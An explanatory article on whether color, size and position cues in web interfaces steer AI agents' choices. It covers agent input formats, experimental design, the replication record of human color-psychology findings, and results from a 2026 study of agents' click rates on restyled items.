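# Do color and layout cues in choice interfaces steer AI agents?

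## What is a presentation-only cue, and how does an AI agent perceive it?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as clicking, booking or buying, on a user's behalf. Agents do much of this work on websites made for people. Web designers routinely use color, size and placement to draw people toward one option, and since 2025 several research groups have tested whether these cues also change what agents choose.

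Suppose a booking page lists two hotels, the Alder and the Birch. Both cost $140 a night, have a rating of 4.5, and are ten minutes from the station. The Alder's card has an orange background, and the Birch's is white. A user asks an agent to book one of them, and the agent books the Alder. The orange background may have influenced the choice. Alternatively, the Alder may have come first on the page, the model may favor the name "Alder", or the choice may have been nearly random and could change on another run. It is also possible that the model received no information about the color, in which case color cannot explain the choice.

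### How a page reaches an agent

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent observes the current state of the page, reasons about the next step, acts, and takes the result into account in its next decision. In one such system, described in Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, the model responds to the user's request with a call such as "take a screenshot" or "left-click at these coordinates". A separate program, which the developer runs, carries out the call and sends back an image or a short acknowledgment. The cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text instead. The model can therefore learn about the Alder's orange card only from what the program sends back.

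*Affora* (Gao, 2026), a design system for pages that both people and agents use, separates what an interface paints (color, typography, spacing, composition) from what it declares (its controls, their names, their current state, the available choices). Agents differ mostly in which of these layers they receive.

Screenshot-based agents receive the painted layer as rendered pixels. They run on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Kang and colleagues include OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google in this group. The image shows the orange card, including its size and position on the screen. If the Birch is below the bottom edge of the window, this kind of agent has to take an extra action, scrolling down, before it can consider it. Screenshots are also commonly used in testing. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents,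 supports several kinds of input but uses screenshots alone for its main results, because they are available for every desktop, phone and web application.

Text-based agents see no pixels. Many of them read the accessibility tree, a structured outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive software. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, each object in the tree has a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state (a ticked or unticked box, for instance). Color is not on the list. In the format that Anthropic uses for its browser agent, the hotel page would come out roughly like this:

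```
link "Alder Hotel, $140, rated 4.5" [ref_1]
link "Birch Hotel, $140, rated 4.5" [ref_2]
```

The outline omits the orange but keeps the order of the cards, and may even make it clearer. On the screen the two cards could stand side by side with neither obviously first, but the outline has to list one before the other. *A11y-Compressor* (2026), a method for shortening such outlines, addresses this mismatch between the tree's hierarchy and the visual layout, which causes spatial relationships to be lost. Some tools can restore part of the geometry. *Snapshots*, from the documentation of the browser-automation tool Playwright, describes an option that adds each element's position, width and height in pixels. With the option on, a text-based agent could learn from the numbers that the Alder's card is twice as large as the Birch's, but not that it is orange.

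Other text-based agents read the page's code, the HTML from which the browser draws the page. Here the fate of a color depends on small technical choices. A designer might have written the Alder's card like this:

```
<div class="card featured" style="background:#ff9800">
```

An agent given this line receives a color value (#ff9800 is an orange) and the word "featured", which no human visitor sees. Developers usually trim the code first, since raw HTML is long. One pruning program in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) deletes the page's style, script and link tags, which also removes any color set in a separate style sheet. *Prune4Web* (2025) keeps more. Its filter scores page elements by how well their text matches the task and gives some weight to attributes such as "class" and "id", since these may carry hints about meaning. A class name like "featured" could therefore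 raise the Alder's score before the model compares the hotels. A color experiment on this kind of agent may actually test the effect of class names, and researchers would have to inspect the trimmed code to find out.

An agent may also bypass the page. Gao mentions WebMCP, which lets a web application expose operations that an agent calls directly. A hotel site might answer such a call with a plain list of names, prices and ratings, and models are given similar lists in some of the experiments on order. These lists have no styling, but their items still appear in a particular order.

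For the hotel page, the cues get through as follows.

| Cue | Screenshot | Page code | Accessibility tree | Data list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange background | Yes | Only through leftover color values or class names | No | No |
| Larger card | Yes | Only through leftover size values or class names | Only if the tool adds coordinates | No |
| Place in the order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preselected hotel | Yes | Usually, as an attribute | Yes, as a state | Only if a field records it |
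| "Recommended" badge | Yes | Yes, as text | Yes, as text | Only if a field records it |

Real products can fit more than one of these columns. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model both the accessibility tree and screenshots, and the model switches between them. The documentation advises reading the tree first, since that often costs less, and using screenshots when layout, images or rendering matter. The same agent on the same hotel page might therefore see the orange in one run and not in the next. Anthropic also tells developers to cap a reading of the tree at 50,000 characters, so on a very long page the last hotels can be missing until the model requests a narrower reading.

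Which manipulative designs an agent falls for can depend on the form of its input. In the tests of *SusBench* (2025), a benchmark of such designs, pop-up ads with a hard-to-see close button caught mainly people and agents that had only screenshots. Agents that used Browser Use, an open-source library that parses the page's code, were much less susceptible. But the screenshot-only agents were better at avoiding ads disguised as ordinary buttons, with avoidance rates almost 40% apart, probably because Browser Use gave its agents a fake checkout button without the advertisement label above it. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), turning on vision made two of three agents more susceptible to dark patterns, which are designs that push users toward choices they would not otherwise make, and made the third less susceptible. Any finding about how agents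 respond to color therefore needs to include the kind of input they received, since an agent that reads only the accessibility tree gets no color information.

### Which cues are presentation-only?

A presentation-only cue changes how or where a page shows an option without changing the option's content, price or consequences. The orange card is an example. An informative cue, such as a rating or review count, gives the chooser information about the option. The distinction matters because an agent that follows an informative cue, for example by booking the better-rated hotel, can be using good judgment rather than being steered. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule in its tests of permission dialogs. The designer may change how the dialog presents the choices and how the user moves through it, but not the user's instructions, the available permissions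 or what those permissions do.

As a rough test, a cue is presentation-only if removing it leaves the page with just as much information about the option. Four common designs are hard to classify this way.

A "Recommended" badge on a hotel listing is informative because it is a claim about the hotel. This is true even when an experimenter has assigned the badge at random, since the agent cannot know that. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" below product titles, for agents that read trimmed HTML and saw no images. Their experiments measure how much weight agents give to claims. Testing whether a badge's color matters would require keeping the wording and changing only the color.

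A preselected box changes what happens if the agent does nothing, even though the hotels stay the same. It also adds a click to choosing the alternative, and an agent might reasonably take it as the site's recommendation. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish preselection, which sets an option as the default before the agent acts, from prominence, which emphasizes an option through styling without selecting it. Prominence is presentation-only, while preselection needs separate evidence, especially because text-based agents receive the state of a box but not a highlight.

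Red text on a warning is informative by convention. *Understanding SC 1.4.1 Use of Color (Level A)*, guidance from the web standards body W3C, covers color with an assigned meaning, including red for errors and required form fields. Turning the words "non-refundable" red in effect adds the message "take this seriously". A red background behind a hotel with no warning has no assigned meaning, so it is presentation-only, like the orange card, although an agent might still associate it with trouble.

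Position is the hardest of the four cues to classify. When a list is sorted by quality, the top hotel is the best one, and an agent that picks it has used good evidence with little effort. Real sites seldom list items at random, so a habit of picking early items could serve a user well most of the time. Position is a presentation-only cue when the order is unrelated to the items' merit, and in an experiment researchers have to shuffle the items to ensure this.

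### The basic experiment

The standard test shows the agent the same page many times with the cue and many times without it, and compares the choice rates. Many runs are necessary because models usually sample their output with some randomness, so an identical page can yield different picks. The choice rate with the cue minus the rate without it is the percentage-point shift, the measure that Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, applied to 48 visual variants. Suppose an agent visits three versions of the hotel page, 100 times each:

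| Version | Books the Alder | Books the Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Both cards white | 60 | 40 |
| Alder orange | 70 | 30 |
| Birch orange | 50 | 50 |

Orange raises the Alder from 60% to 70% and the Birch from 40% to 50%, a shift of 10 percentage points each time. The relative gains are 17% and 25%, which look like two different effects. Cherep and colleagues therefore report absolute points and point out the distinction.

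If a researcher ran only the version with the orange Alder, the orange hotel would win 70% of the time, 20 points above chance. Half of that difference comes from the Alder's own appeal, whatever its source, and half from color. Counterbalancing removes the effect of the Alder's appeal by giving the cue to each option equally often, so that the options' own merits cancel out. The orange hotel wins 70 runs in one version and 50 in the other, an average of 60%, compared with the 50% expected if color had no effect.

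*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth et al., 2026) used a simulated grocery store built on this plan, with two products in each of six categories. In each condition, half of the agents saw the nudge on one set of products and half saw it on the other. The store shuffled the products' positions for every agent. Agents that got no nudge chose the nominal target about 50% of the time, as expected under this design.

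A cue's effect is also easier to detect when the options are matched on price, rating and other merits. If the Alder cost half as much as the Birch, the agent might book it 99 times in 100, and no color could show an effect on top of that. Cherep and colleagues drew pairs of products from a shop catalog and ran their experiment with pairs that were only roughly similar, with pairs that had identical ratings, and with those same pairs after the software had rewritten the prices to be equal. They also dropped products whose titles already contained sales language such as "top-rated". The agent saw each pair under three conditions: no nudge, a nudge on one product, and a nudge on the other. A small nudge changes choices most when the options are tied, so a shift between equal hotels overstates what the same cue would do when one hotel is plainly better.

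Log-odds give a way to put this in numbers. The odds of an event are its chance divided by the chance against it, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. A 50% choice rate has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 60% the odds are 1.5 and the log-odds about 0.41. The orange card, on the counterbalanced figures, adds 0.41. Logit models, the usual statistical tool for yes-or-no choices, treat a cue as adding the same amount on this scale wherever the choice started:

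$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{cue}}}{1-p_{\text{cue}}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{no cue}}}{1-p_{\text{no cue}}} + 0.41$$

For a hotel that the agent already books 90% of the time, the same 0.41 increase in log-odds raises the rate to about 93%, a gain of 3 points compared with 10 at a tie. One drawback of the scale is that a rate of 100% has infinite log-odds. Halimeh and colleagues had this problem when some AI models chose the nudged product every time or nearly every time. They used a Bayesian model, whose prior assumptions keep such estimates finite.

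### What "reliably" requires

A cue steers agents reliably if its effect persists when the test is repeated and shifts choices in the same direction across models, pages and colors. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Repetition comes first because the hotel figures above are weaker evidence than they look. With 100 runs per version, the Alder's rise from 60% to 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it could be due to chance. Pooling both orange versions cuts the margin to about 7 points. More runs would narrow it further, but the result would still apply only to this model on this page. The experimenter has to vary the page to draw a wider conclusion. Wang and colleagues ran each test page only three times, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, but they built ten layouts for every condition in each scenario.

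Averages across models can mislead in a similar way. A mean shift of 5 points toward the orange card could come from ten models that each shift by 5, or from five that shift by 30 toward it and five that shift by 20 away from it. A designer could count on the orange card only in the first case, although the second might worry a user more.

Testing several colors helps show whether an agent responds to hue or to salience. Hue is the color itself, such as red or blue, as distinct from its brightness or its contrast with the background. Salience is how strongly an element stands out from its surroundings. Changing one tends to change the other. Against white, the orange #ff9800 has a contrast ratio of about 2.2 to 1, while a common web blue, #2196f3, has about 3.1 to 1. These fall on opposite sides of 3 to 1, the ratio at which W3C counts a difference in lightness as a visual distinction apart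 from hue. If orange, blue and green cards all gain bookings over white ones, the agent is responding to whatever stands out. To show that it responds to orange itself, a study would have to find that an equally salient blue card gains fewer bookings.

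## What does research on people and color show, and has it been replicated?

The difference between hue and salience also matters for people, but popular accounts of color psychology often blur it by mixing three claims. The first is that people respond to a color's learned meaning, for example becoming more cautious when they see red because they associate it with danger. The second is that a bright or contrasting color draws attention to an option, whatever the color means. The third is that color works as a code that gives people information they can act on, as on a traffic light.

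The most famous findings are about the learned meanings of colors, and most of these effects shrank or vanished when researchers repeated the studies with larger samples. The evidence on attention and color codes is stronger, but neither gives a reason to expect an orange hotel card to get more bookings than an equally striking blue one.

### What people associate with colors

People link colors with emotions quite consistently. *Do we feel colours?* (Jonauskaite and Mohr, 2025) reviewed 132 articles from 1895 to 2022, with 42,266 participants from 64 countries. People linked yellow with joy in 37 of the 41 articles that looked at yellow and specific emotions, and red with anger in 38 of 54. But most colors had several meanings. People also linked red with love in 14 articles, and about as many articles reported that people found red pleasant as unpleasant. They linked blue with sadness about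 as often as with calm. The pattern was clearer for lightness, where people tended to link light colors with positive emotions and dark colors with negative ones.

Most of these studies asked people to match colors with emotion words. That measures what people know about a color, which may differ from how the color affects them. People don't have to see a color to make these associations. In *Feeling Blue or Seeing Red?* (2020), Jonauskaite, Parraga and colleagues showed color patches to 54 people and gave 78 others only the color words. The two groups' associations correlated at .82, where 1 would be a perfect match, although purple was an exception. Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) found in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* that color-blind men make much the same associations as other men. Few researchers have tested whether looking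 at yellow makes anyone happier, and Jonauskaite and Mohr describe the results as inconclusive.

An association between a color and an emotion also may not change what people choose. A traveler who links orange with joy would have to notice the color of the Alder's card, think of joy rather than something else, like the hotel better as a result, and like it enough to choose it over the Birch. The effect is also hard to predict when a color has several meanings. A red card might put travelers off because they think of anger, or attract them because they think of love, so a researcher who sees a shift in either direction can find an association that explains it.

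### Red and test scores

In 2007 Andrew Elliot, Markus Maier and colleagues reported that a glimpse of red lowers people's scores on mental tests. They argued that people associate red with danger, so seeing it during a test makes them think of failure and perform worse. In one experiment, each page of the test booklet had a small participant number in the corner, printed in red, green or black. In another, participants briefly saw a colored rectangle on the cover page. The University of Rochester (2007) announced that even a hint of red would affect performance "to a significant degree".

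The effects were very large for such a small change. Psychologists often measure effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. According to Gnambs (2020), *Limited evidence for the effect of red color on cognitive performance*, red lowered reasoning test scores in three experiments by Elliot's team, by 1.11 (46 participants), 1.14 (30 participants) and 0.51 (57 participants) on this scale. A difference of 1.11 would put the average person in the red group below about 87% of the comparison group.

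Later studies mostly found little or no effect. Kenneth Steele's group at Appalachian State University repeated the experiment on anagrams, in which people unscramble letters to form a word. Steele, Sablan and colleagues (2017) reported their third failure to replicate it in *The Effect of Red on Performance in an Achievement Task*, and a fourth attempt with 421 participants gave a d of −0.04, where a minus sign means lower scores with red. Other researchers tested 187 British adults and found differences of −0.04 in verbal reasoning and −0.01 in general knowledge. Red did not lower scores in any of three experiments on knowledge tests in higher education, which had 76, 164 and 87 participants. In the smallest, the red group scored somewhat higher, though the difference could have been chance.

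Gnambs combined 67 effects of color on test performance from 38 independent samples in a meta-analysis. The average effect was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to −0.03). The effect was close to zero for anagrams and knowledge tests. Only reasoning tests showed a clear drop, and it shrank as studies accumulated, from an average of −0.86 in the first studies to −0.34 in the full set.

Even that figure is probably too high. If researchers publish every study they run, small studies should scatter on both sides of the true effect, but in the research on red, small studies with unimpressive results seemed to be missing. Gnambs tested for this in seven ways, six of which also gave corrected estimates of the overall effect, ranging from −0.02 to 0.04. For reasoning tests alone, the effect became slightly positive after correction but was not reliably different from zero.

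### Red and attractiveness

Elliot and Daniela Niesta proposed in 2008 that red makes people more attractive to the opposite sex. They asked male undergraduates to rate photographs of women in which the background or the woman's shirt was either red or another color (white, gray or green). They ran five experiments, according to PsyPost's *The color red influences men's perception of attractiveness*. Cottier (2021) reports in *Are Humans Wired to Find the Color Red Seductive?* that red raised the ratings in every variation and that the men were not conscious of its influence. Elliot and colleagues later reported the same effect in women rating men.

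Peperkoorn, Roberts and Pollet (2016), in *Revisiting the Red Effect on Attractiveness and Sexual Receptivity*, tested 830 men in three experiments and found no red effect in any of them. Dutch men rated a woman in red, white and black in the first experiment, and American men did so in the second. The third repeated an earlier study that had found a red effect, with a much larger sample. For women rating men, Wagge, Baciu and colleagues (2019) pooled nine student replications with 640 participants. The teams had preregistered their plans before collecting data. A red border around the photograph changed the average rating by −0.07 points, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.16.

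Robert Calin-Jageman and Gabrielle Lehmann also tried to match Elliot's experiments closely, down to the shades of red, and consulted him on the design. They found a weak increase in attraction among men and a weak decrease among women. The three then worked together on a meta-analysis, despite disagreeing about the hypothesis. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Red on Perceived Attractiveness* (Lehmann, Elliot and Calin-Jageman, 2018) found an average effect of 0.26 for men rating women, based on 2,961 participants, and 0.13 for women rating men, based on 2,739. Results varied widely between studies. For women's ratings, there was evidence that publication bias had inflated the average, and preregistered studies may have found smaller effects. For men's ratings, the tests for this bias were equivocal.

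So a small effect on men's ratings remains possible. But we can't infer how often anyone would choose differently from a 0.26 shift in how attractive men rate someone in a photograph.

### Red and blue backgrounds

Ravi Mehta and Rui Zhu published six studies in *Science* in 2009 on red and blue. They argued that red signals danger and makes people careful, which helps with detailed work, while blue suggests openness and helps with creative work. Red improved proofreading and memory, and blue led people to think of more creative uses for a brick. Some of the studies measured consumer preferences. With red, people preferred brands that stressed safety, while with blue they preferred brands that stressed style or adventure. People also rated a camera ad more highly with red when it focused on product details.

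*Failure to replicate the Mehta and Zhu (2009) color-priming effect* (Steele, 2013) reports a direct replication of the first of the six, chosen because its effects were large, between 0.81 and 1.1, and its design was simple. The original 69 participants solved 12 anagrams on a red, white or blue screen. They were faster on red when the answer was linked with avoiding trouble, such as "prevent", and faster on blue when it was linked with pursuing something, such as "adventure". Steele used the same anagrams and colors with 263 people, enough for a 95% chance of detecting even a small effect of this kind. He calibrated the monitors and excluded people who failed a color-vision test.

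The predicted pattern did not appear. The combination of background color and word type explained less than 1% of the variation in solution times. People took an average of 10.6 seconds to solve words like "adventure" on red and 15.6 seconds on blue, the reverse of the prediction. The original materials were also flawed, because the neutral words were shorter than the others and nobody had checked that the words aroused the intended motives. Steele points out that "guarantee", which Mehta and Zhu classed as an avoidance word, could just as well attract a buyer. His experiment did not test the other five studies, including those on brands and ads.

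### Red clothing in combat sports

Olympic boxing, taekwondo and wrestling come close to a natural experiment on color, because the draw decides which athlete wears red and which wears blue. Hill and Barton analyzed the 2004 Games in *Red enhances human performance in contests* (2005) and found that red was associated with winning in all four events they examined. Red had more winners than blue in 16 of 21 rounds and in 19 of 29 weight classes, as Live Science reported in *Red Outfits Give Athletes Advantage*. The advantage was statistically clear only among evenly matched opponents, where a small influence could tip the result.

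Leonard Peperkoorn and colleagues have since examined 6,589 contests from seven Summer Olympics and nine World Boxing Championships. Red won 50.5% of the Olympic contests from 1996 to 2020 and 51.5% of close contests, according to VU Amsterdam's *The fragility of the red advantage in Olympic combat sports* (2025). Neither figure differed significantly from an even split. Red had won 56% of close contests up to 2005, but that period includes the 2004 Games, where Hill and Barton first noticed the pattern, so it is not an independent test of their idea. Pollet and Peperkoorn (2013), in *Fading red?*, likewise found no evidence that the color of fighters' trunks influenced results in the Ultimate Fighting Championship.

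One explanation for the decline is that red influenced referees, who now have less power to award points. Norbert Hagemann and colleagues tested this influence in 2008 by showing experienced taekwondo referees the same video clips twice, digitally swapping the fighters' colors the second time. The referees gave more points to whichever fighter wore red. Differences between the fighters can't explain this result, but it is unclear whether referees judged red fighters to be more dominant or simply noticed their hits more easily. Electronic scoring entered Olympic taekwondo in 2012. Durham University's *Red advantage fades in power* (2025) cites such technology and clearer rules as likely reasons for the decline, and adds that awareness of the original finding may have played a part.

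Taekwondo results from before and after the switch from manual to electronic scoring give this account limited support. *The effect of the colour red in 20 years of Olympic taekwondo* (Apollaro, Falcó and colleagues, 2023) covered 878 matches. Men in red won significantly more often under manual scoring (p = 0.034, meaning a result at least this uneven would occur 3.4% of the time if color had no effect), and the overall advantage disappeared under electronic scoring. Women in red had no overall advantage even under manual scoring, and in several subgroups women in blue won more.

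The published statistics also suggest that the analysis counted each match twice, once for the winner and once for the loser. There were 24 men's semifinals under manual scoring (two in each of four weight classes at three Games), and the reported figures correspond to 16 wins for red. Apollaro and colleagues give a p-value of 0.021 for this result, but if each match is counted once, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Counting each match once also raises the p-value for the men's overall result to about 0.13.

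### How early effects became too large

Small samples make results noisy, and they also inflate published effects when journals favor positive findings. The reasoning studies in the meta-analysis by Gnambs typically had about 38 participants. If red really lowered scores by 0.34 standard deviations, a study of this size would detect the effect only about 18% of the time. With 19 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.66 standard deviations to be statistically significant, nearly twice the assumed true effect. Every study that found a significant drop would therefore have overestimated it. If the other studies went unpublished, the published average would be far too high even if every reported number were accurate.

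Flexible analysis adds to the problem, because researchers can choose what to report after seeing their data. In the anagram replication, Steele had set out to test whether each color helped people solve anagrams of a particular type of word faster, and found that it did not. But background color had a significant overall effect on solution times (p = 0.03), with faster solutions on red than on blue. A less careful researcher could have presented this as a discovery that red speeds up thinking. When Steele analyzed the logarithms of the times, which gives less weight to a few very slow answers, the p-value rose to 0.11, and he reported both results.

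An unbroken run of successful experiments can be a warning sign. The psychologist Gregory Francis has pointed out that the chance of several independent experiments all succeeding is the product of their individual chances. If six experiments each have a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that all six succeed is 1 in 64. According to the British Psychological Society's *Seeing red*, Francis also criticized Elliot's work on women's attraction to men in red, arguing that the researchers had either left out null results or run experiments improperly.

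In 2022, a larger dispute arose over how much publication bias matters in research on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave the options available. Color is only one possible part of a nudge. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and reported an average effect of 0.43. They found signs of this bias and ran a sensitivity analysis, but still concluded that nudges work across many kinds of behavior.

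Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They used several statistical models of how studies get selected for publication. One type estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published than nonsignificant ones, then gives the nonsignificant results more weight to compensate. They combined the models, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. The estimated average effect fell to 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

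The title of the reanalysis is easy to read too broadly. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely among studies, so some nudges could work well even if the average effect is near zero. An average over default pension plans, reminder letters and cafeteria layouts does not show how well any one of them works. Corrections for publication bias also rest on assumptions. Small studies can find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as a more intensive intervention, and a correction may wrongly adjust for this as if it were selective publication.

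*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids part of this difficulty because it covers all the trials run by two large American nudge units, whether published or not. Those trials raised the rate of the desired behavior by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for trials in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed most of the gap to selective publication combined with small samples. The small but real effect in the complete set seems a better starting expectation for a presentation cue than either headline figure from the dispute.

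### How defenders of color effects reply

Elliot has not accepted that the failed replications settle the matter. He has long criticized poor methods in color research, including research from his own side. In *Color and psychological functioning*, Elliot (2015) lists experimenters who knew which color a participant would see, failure to screen for color blindness, and samples that were too small. He particularly stresses uncontrolled color, since a researcher who compares a vivid red with a pale blue also changes lightness and saturation, and "red" may differ between monitors. When the 2018 meta-analysis on attractiveness found only a small effect, Elliot replied that a meta-analysis is only as strong as the studies in it, and that these were not strong.

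This is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but it applies to the original findings at least as much as to the replications. According to the documentation of its dataset, *dat.lehmann2018*, the meta-analysis on attractiveness recorded whether each study's red was close to the original shade and whether the comparison color matched it in lightness and saturation. Effects on men may have been largest with the original shade, which would support Elliot's argument, but Calin-Jageman told Cottier that it would be "really weird" if the effect worked for only one shade of red. For test scores, Gnambs found no sign that effects depended on how well researchers matched the colors, which comparison color they used, or whether participants saw the color on paper or on a screen.

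Defenders also cite Elliot and Maier's color-in-context theory, which holds that a color's meaning depends on the setting, so red means something different on a date than in an exam. In *Color in Context*, Meier, D'Agostino and colleagues (2012) tested this by sending participants to what they believed was an interview. After seeing red, people walked faster when they expected to talk about dating and more slowly when they expected questions about intelligence. Blue had no such effect. On this view, pooling studies from different settings could cancel out real but opposite effects.

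Color associations must depend at least partly on context, since green suggests freshness on a salad and mold on yogurt. But this theory can defend the disputed findings only if researchers name the context and the direction of the effect in advance. The replications of the anagram and attractiveness experiments kept the context of the originals and still found little effect. Designers also can't use the theory to predict what a red "Book now" button will do until someone decides whether booking a hotel is more like dating or taking an exam.

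### Color as a way of attracting attention

Salience, or how much an item stands out, can change people's choices, and the evidence for this does not depend on what colors mean. *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments in which people chose among real snack foods after seeing them very briefly. The researchers knew how much each participant liked the snacks, and they changed the images so that some items stood out more than others. When people had to choose very quickly, salience influenced their choices more than their own preferences did. The bias toward items that stood out grew when participants did another mental task at the same time, and it was strongest when they had no strong preference among the snacks.

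The proposed explanation is that people look first and longer at what stands out, and tend to choose what they have looked at. A hurried shopper may never properly consider the duller packages. The result applies best to hurried choices among similar products, so we can't assume the effect is as large for someone who spends ten minutes comparing hotels.

Even color effects explained by visibility can fail to replicate. Judo athletes wear blue or white, and researchers found that blue won more often at the 2004 Olympics. They suggested that an athlete in blue could see a bright white opponent's moves more easily. According to Durham University's summary of the research, a later analysis of 71 major tournaments found no advantage for either color after accounting for how organizers had allocated the colors and for the athletes' previous experience and recovery times.

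Website tests often change hue and salience at the same time. In a well-known example, *The Button Color A/B Test* (2011), Joshua Porter described an experiment for the marketing software company HubSpot. Some visitors to a company's home page saw a green button, and others saw an otherwise identical red one. Over about 2,000 visits, the red button got 21% more clicks. The page already used green elsewhere, so the red button also stood out more. Visitors may have responded to the color red or to the contrast with the rest of the page. Porter warned readers not to turn their green buttons red without testing the change first.

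More visitors would have made the estimate more precise but would not have shown whether the red button won because of its hue or its contrast with the page. To distinguish between these explanations, Porter would have needed to test both buttons on at least a second page, decorated in red. Hue would be a plausible cause if the red button won there too, but contrast would be more likely if the green one won.

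The exact shades matter too, as with the orange and blue hotel cards. Against white, pure red (#ff0000) contrasts more than the brightest green a screen can show (#00ff00) but less than a darker green (#008000), so a "red against green" test could give either button the advantage, depending on the shade of green.

### Color as a code

Many food packages in Britain have colored panels for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt, with red for high amounts, amber for medium and green for low. This color is an informative cue, unlike the orange background on the hotel card.

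People understand traffic-light labels well. Borgmeier and Westenhoefer (2009), in *Impact of different food label formats on healthiness evaluation and food choice of consumers*, randomly assigned 420 German adults to see foods with one of several kinds of label or none. The group with traffic-light labels was best at identifying the healthier of two foods. But when participants put together a day's meals, the type of label made no significant difference to what they chose.

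Results from real purchases are mixed. *Impact of front-of-pack "traffic-light" nutrition labelling on consumer food purchases in the UK* (Sacks, Rayner and Swinburn, 2009) compared sales of ready meals and sandwiches at a large British retailer before and after it introduced traffic-light labels, and found no shift toward healthier products. The study covered a small range of foods over only a few weeks, so it could have missed slower changes.

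*A 2-Phase Labeling and Choice Architecture Intervention to Improve Healthy Food and Beverage Choices* (Thorndike, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2012) tested color-coded labels in a Boston hospital cafeteria. In the first phase, the cafeteria labeled everything on sale red, yellow or green to show how healthy it was, and sales of red-labeled drinks fell by 16.5%. In the second phase, it also moved healthy items to more visible and convenient places, and sales of red-labeled drinks fell by a further 11.4%. Sales of bottled water rose by about a quarter in the first phase but not at two comparison cafeterias in the same hospital, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation. The first phase shows that color-coded labels can change purchases, but not how much the color contributed, because the labels also gave customers a health rating they had not had before. The same rating in black and white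 might have worked too.

Once people have learned a color code, they may apply it where it carries no information. In *Does Green Mean Healthy?* (2013), Jonathon Schuldt asked students about a candy bar with a green or red calorie label. Both labels listed the same number of calories, but students judged the bar with the green label to be healthier. A presentation-only cue shifted their judgment because it resembled an informative one. The experiment was small, and Schuldt measured opinions about the candy rather than purchases.

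## Does changing an option's color or size change what agents pick?

In the most direct test so far, giving an item a colored background raised agents' click rate on it by an average of 11.7 percentage points. But some colors produced much larger gains, at least two each reduced clicks from some agent, and the most effective color for one agent had little effect on another. Larger cards increased clicks from some agents, while text color and typeface had no consistent effect. A few experiments from late 2026 are relevant, but nobody appears to have repeated the original test on models released since mid-2026.

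### Restyling one item on real pages

Yu and colleagues released their study in January 2026 and published it that July in the *Findings* of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They saved copies of five real pages: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels in San Francisco on Booking, hotels near Yellowstone on Expedia, and news stories on NPR. The first item on each page was the target. The team restyled it by editing the page's CSS, the code that controls how a page looks, without changing the item's text, price or function. The Amazon target was a basic HP laptop with 4 GB of memory. It had an orange background in one version and larger type in another, while the other laptops kept their usual look.

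The paper lists 48 such variants, covering background color, text color, typeface, font size, card size, blur or sharpness, and the item's place on the page. Three of the four screenshot-based agents were small open models (UI-TARS 7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.1V-9B), and the fourth was OpenAI's commercial computer-use agent (CUA). The prompt asked for the "best" laptop, hotel or story. Each agent saw a window 1,200 pixels high, could scroll or click, and had to describe every visible item before acting.

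The team ran each variant 50 times and measured the click rate and the mention rate. The click rate is the share of runs in which the agent's click landed inside the target's box. The mention rate is the share in which another language model found a reference to the target in the agent's written reasoning.

Because the same laptop appears in both versions of the page, its own appeal cannot explain a difference in clicks. The other laptops differ from it in price and quality, so the test also covers the realistic case where some options are better than others. The main limitation is that the restyled item was always first on the page, where these agents were already inclined to click. The results do not show whether an orange background would help a hotel listed tenth.

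### Which colors gained clicks?

The average of 11.7 points covers seven background colors. Yu and colleagues conclude that high-contrast backgrounds consistently attract agents. Their rankings of the ten most-clicked and ten least-clicked variants for each agent give a more mixed picture:

| Background | UI-TARS 7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.1V-9B | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.6% | 32% | 28% | 36.4% |
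| Orange #ff9800 | – | 41% | 66% | 49.6% |
| Yellow #ffeb3b | – | 49% | 64% | 47.0% |
| Green #4caf50 | – | 61% | 77% | – |
| Cyan #00bcd4 | – | – | 61% | 48.8% |
| Dark blue #1976d2 | 36.3% | – | 54% | 47.3% |
| Purple #9c27b0 | – | – | 6% | 44.5% |
| Pink #e91e63 | 17.5% | – | – | 42.4% |

A dash means that the color was in neither group of ten for that agent. Cyan and pink have dashes for Qwen, whose tenth-highest click rate was 33%, so they could have raised its click rate by at most one percentage point over the original page.

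One reading of the average, that any color attracts agents, fits OpenAI's agent fairly well but GLM badly. Eight of the ten variants that OpenAI's agent clicked most were backgrounds, with gains of 6 to 13 points, and the differences between them are small enough to be chance. GLM's click rate rose from 28% to 77% with green and fell to 6% with purple.

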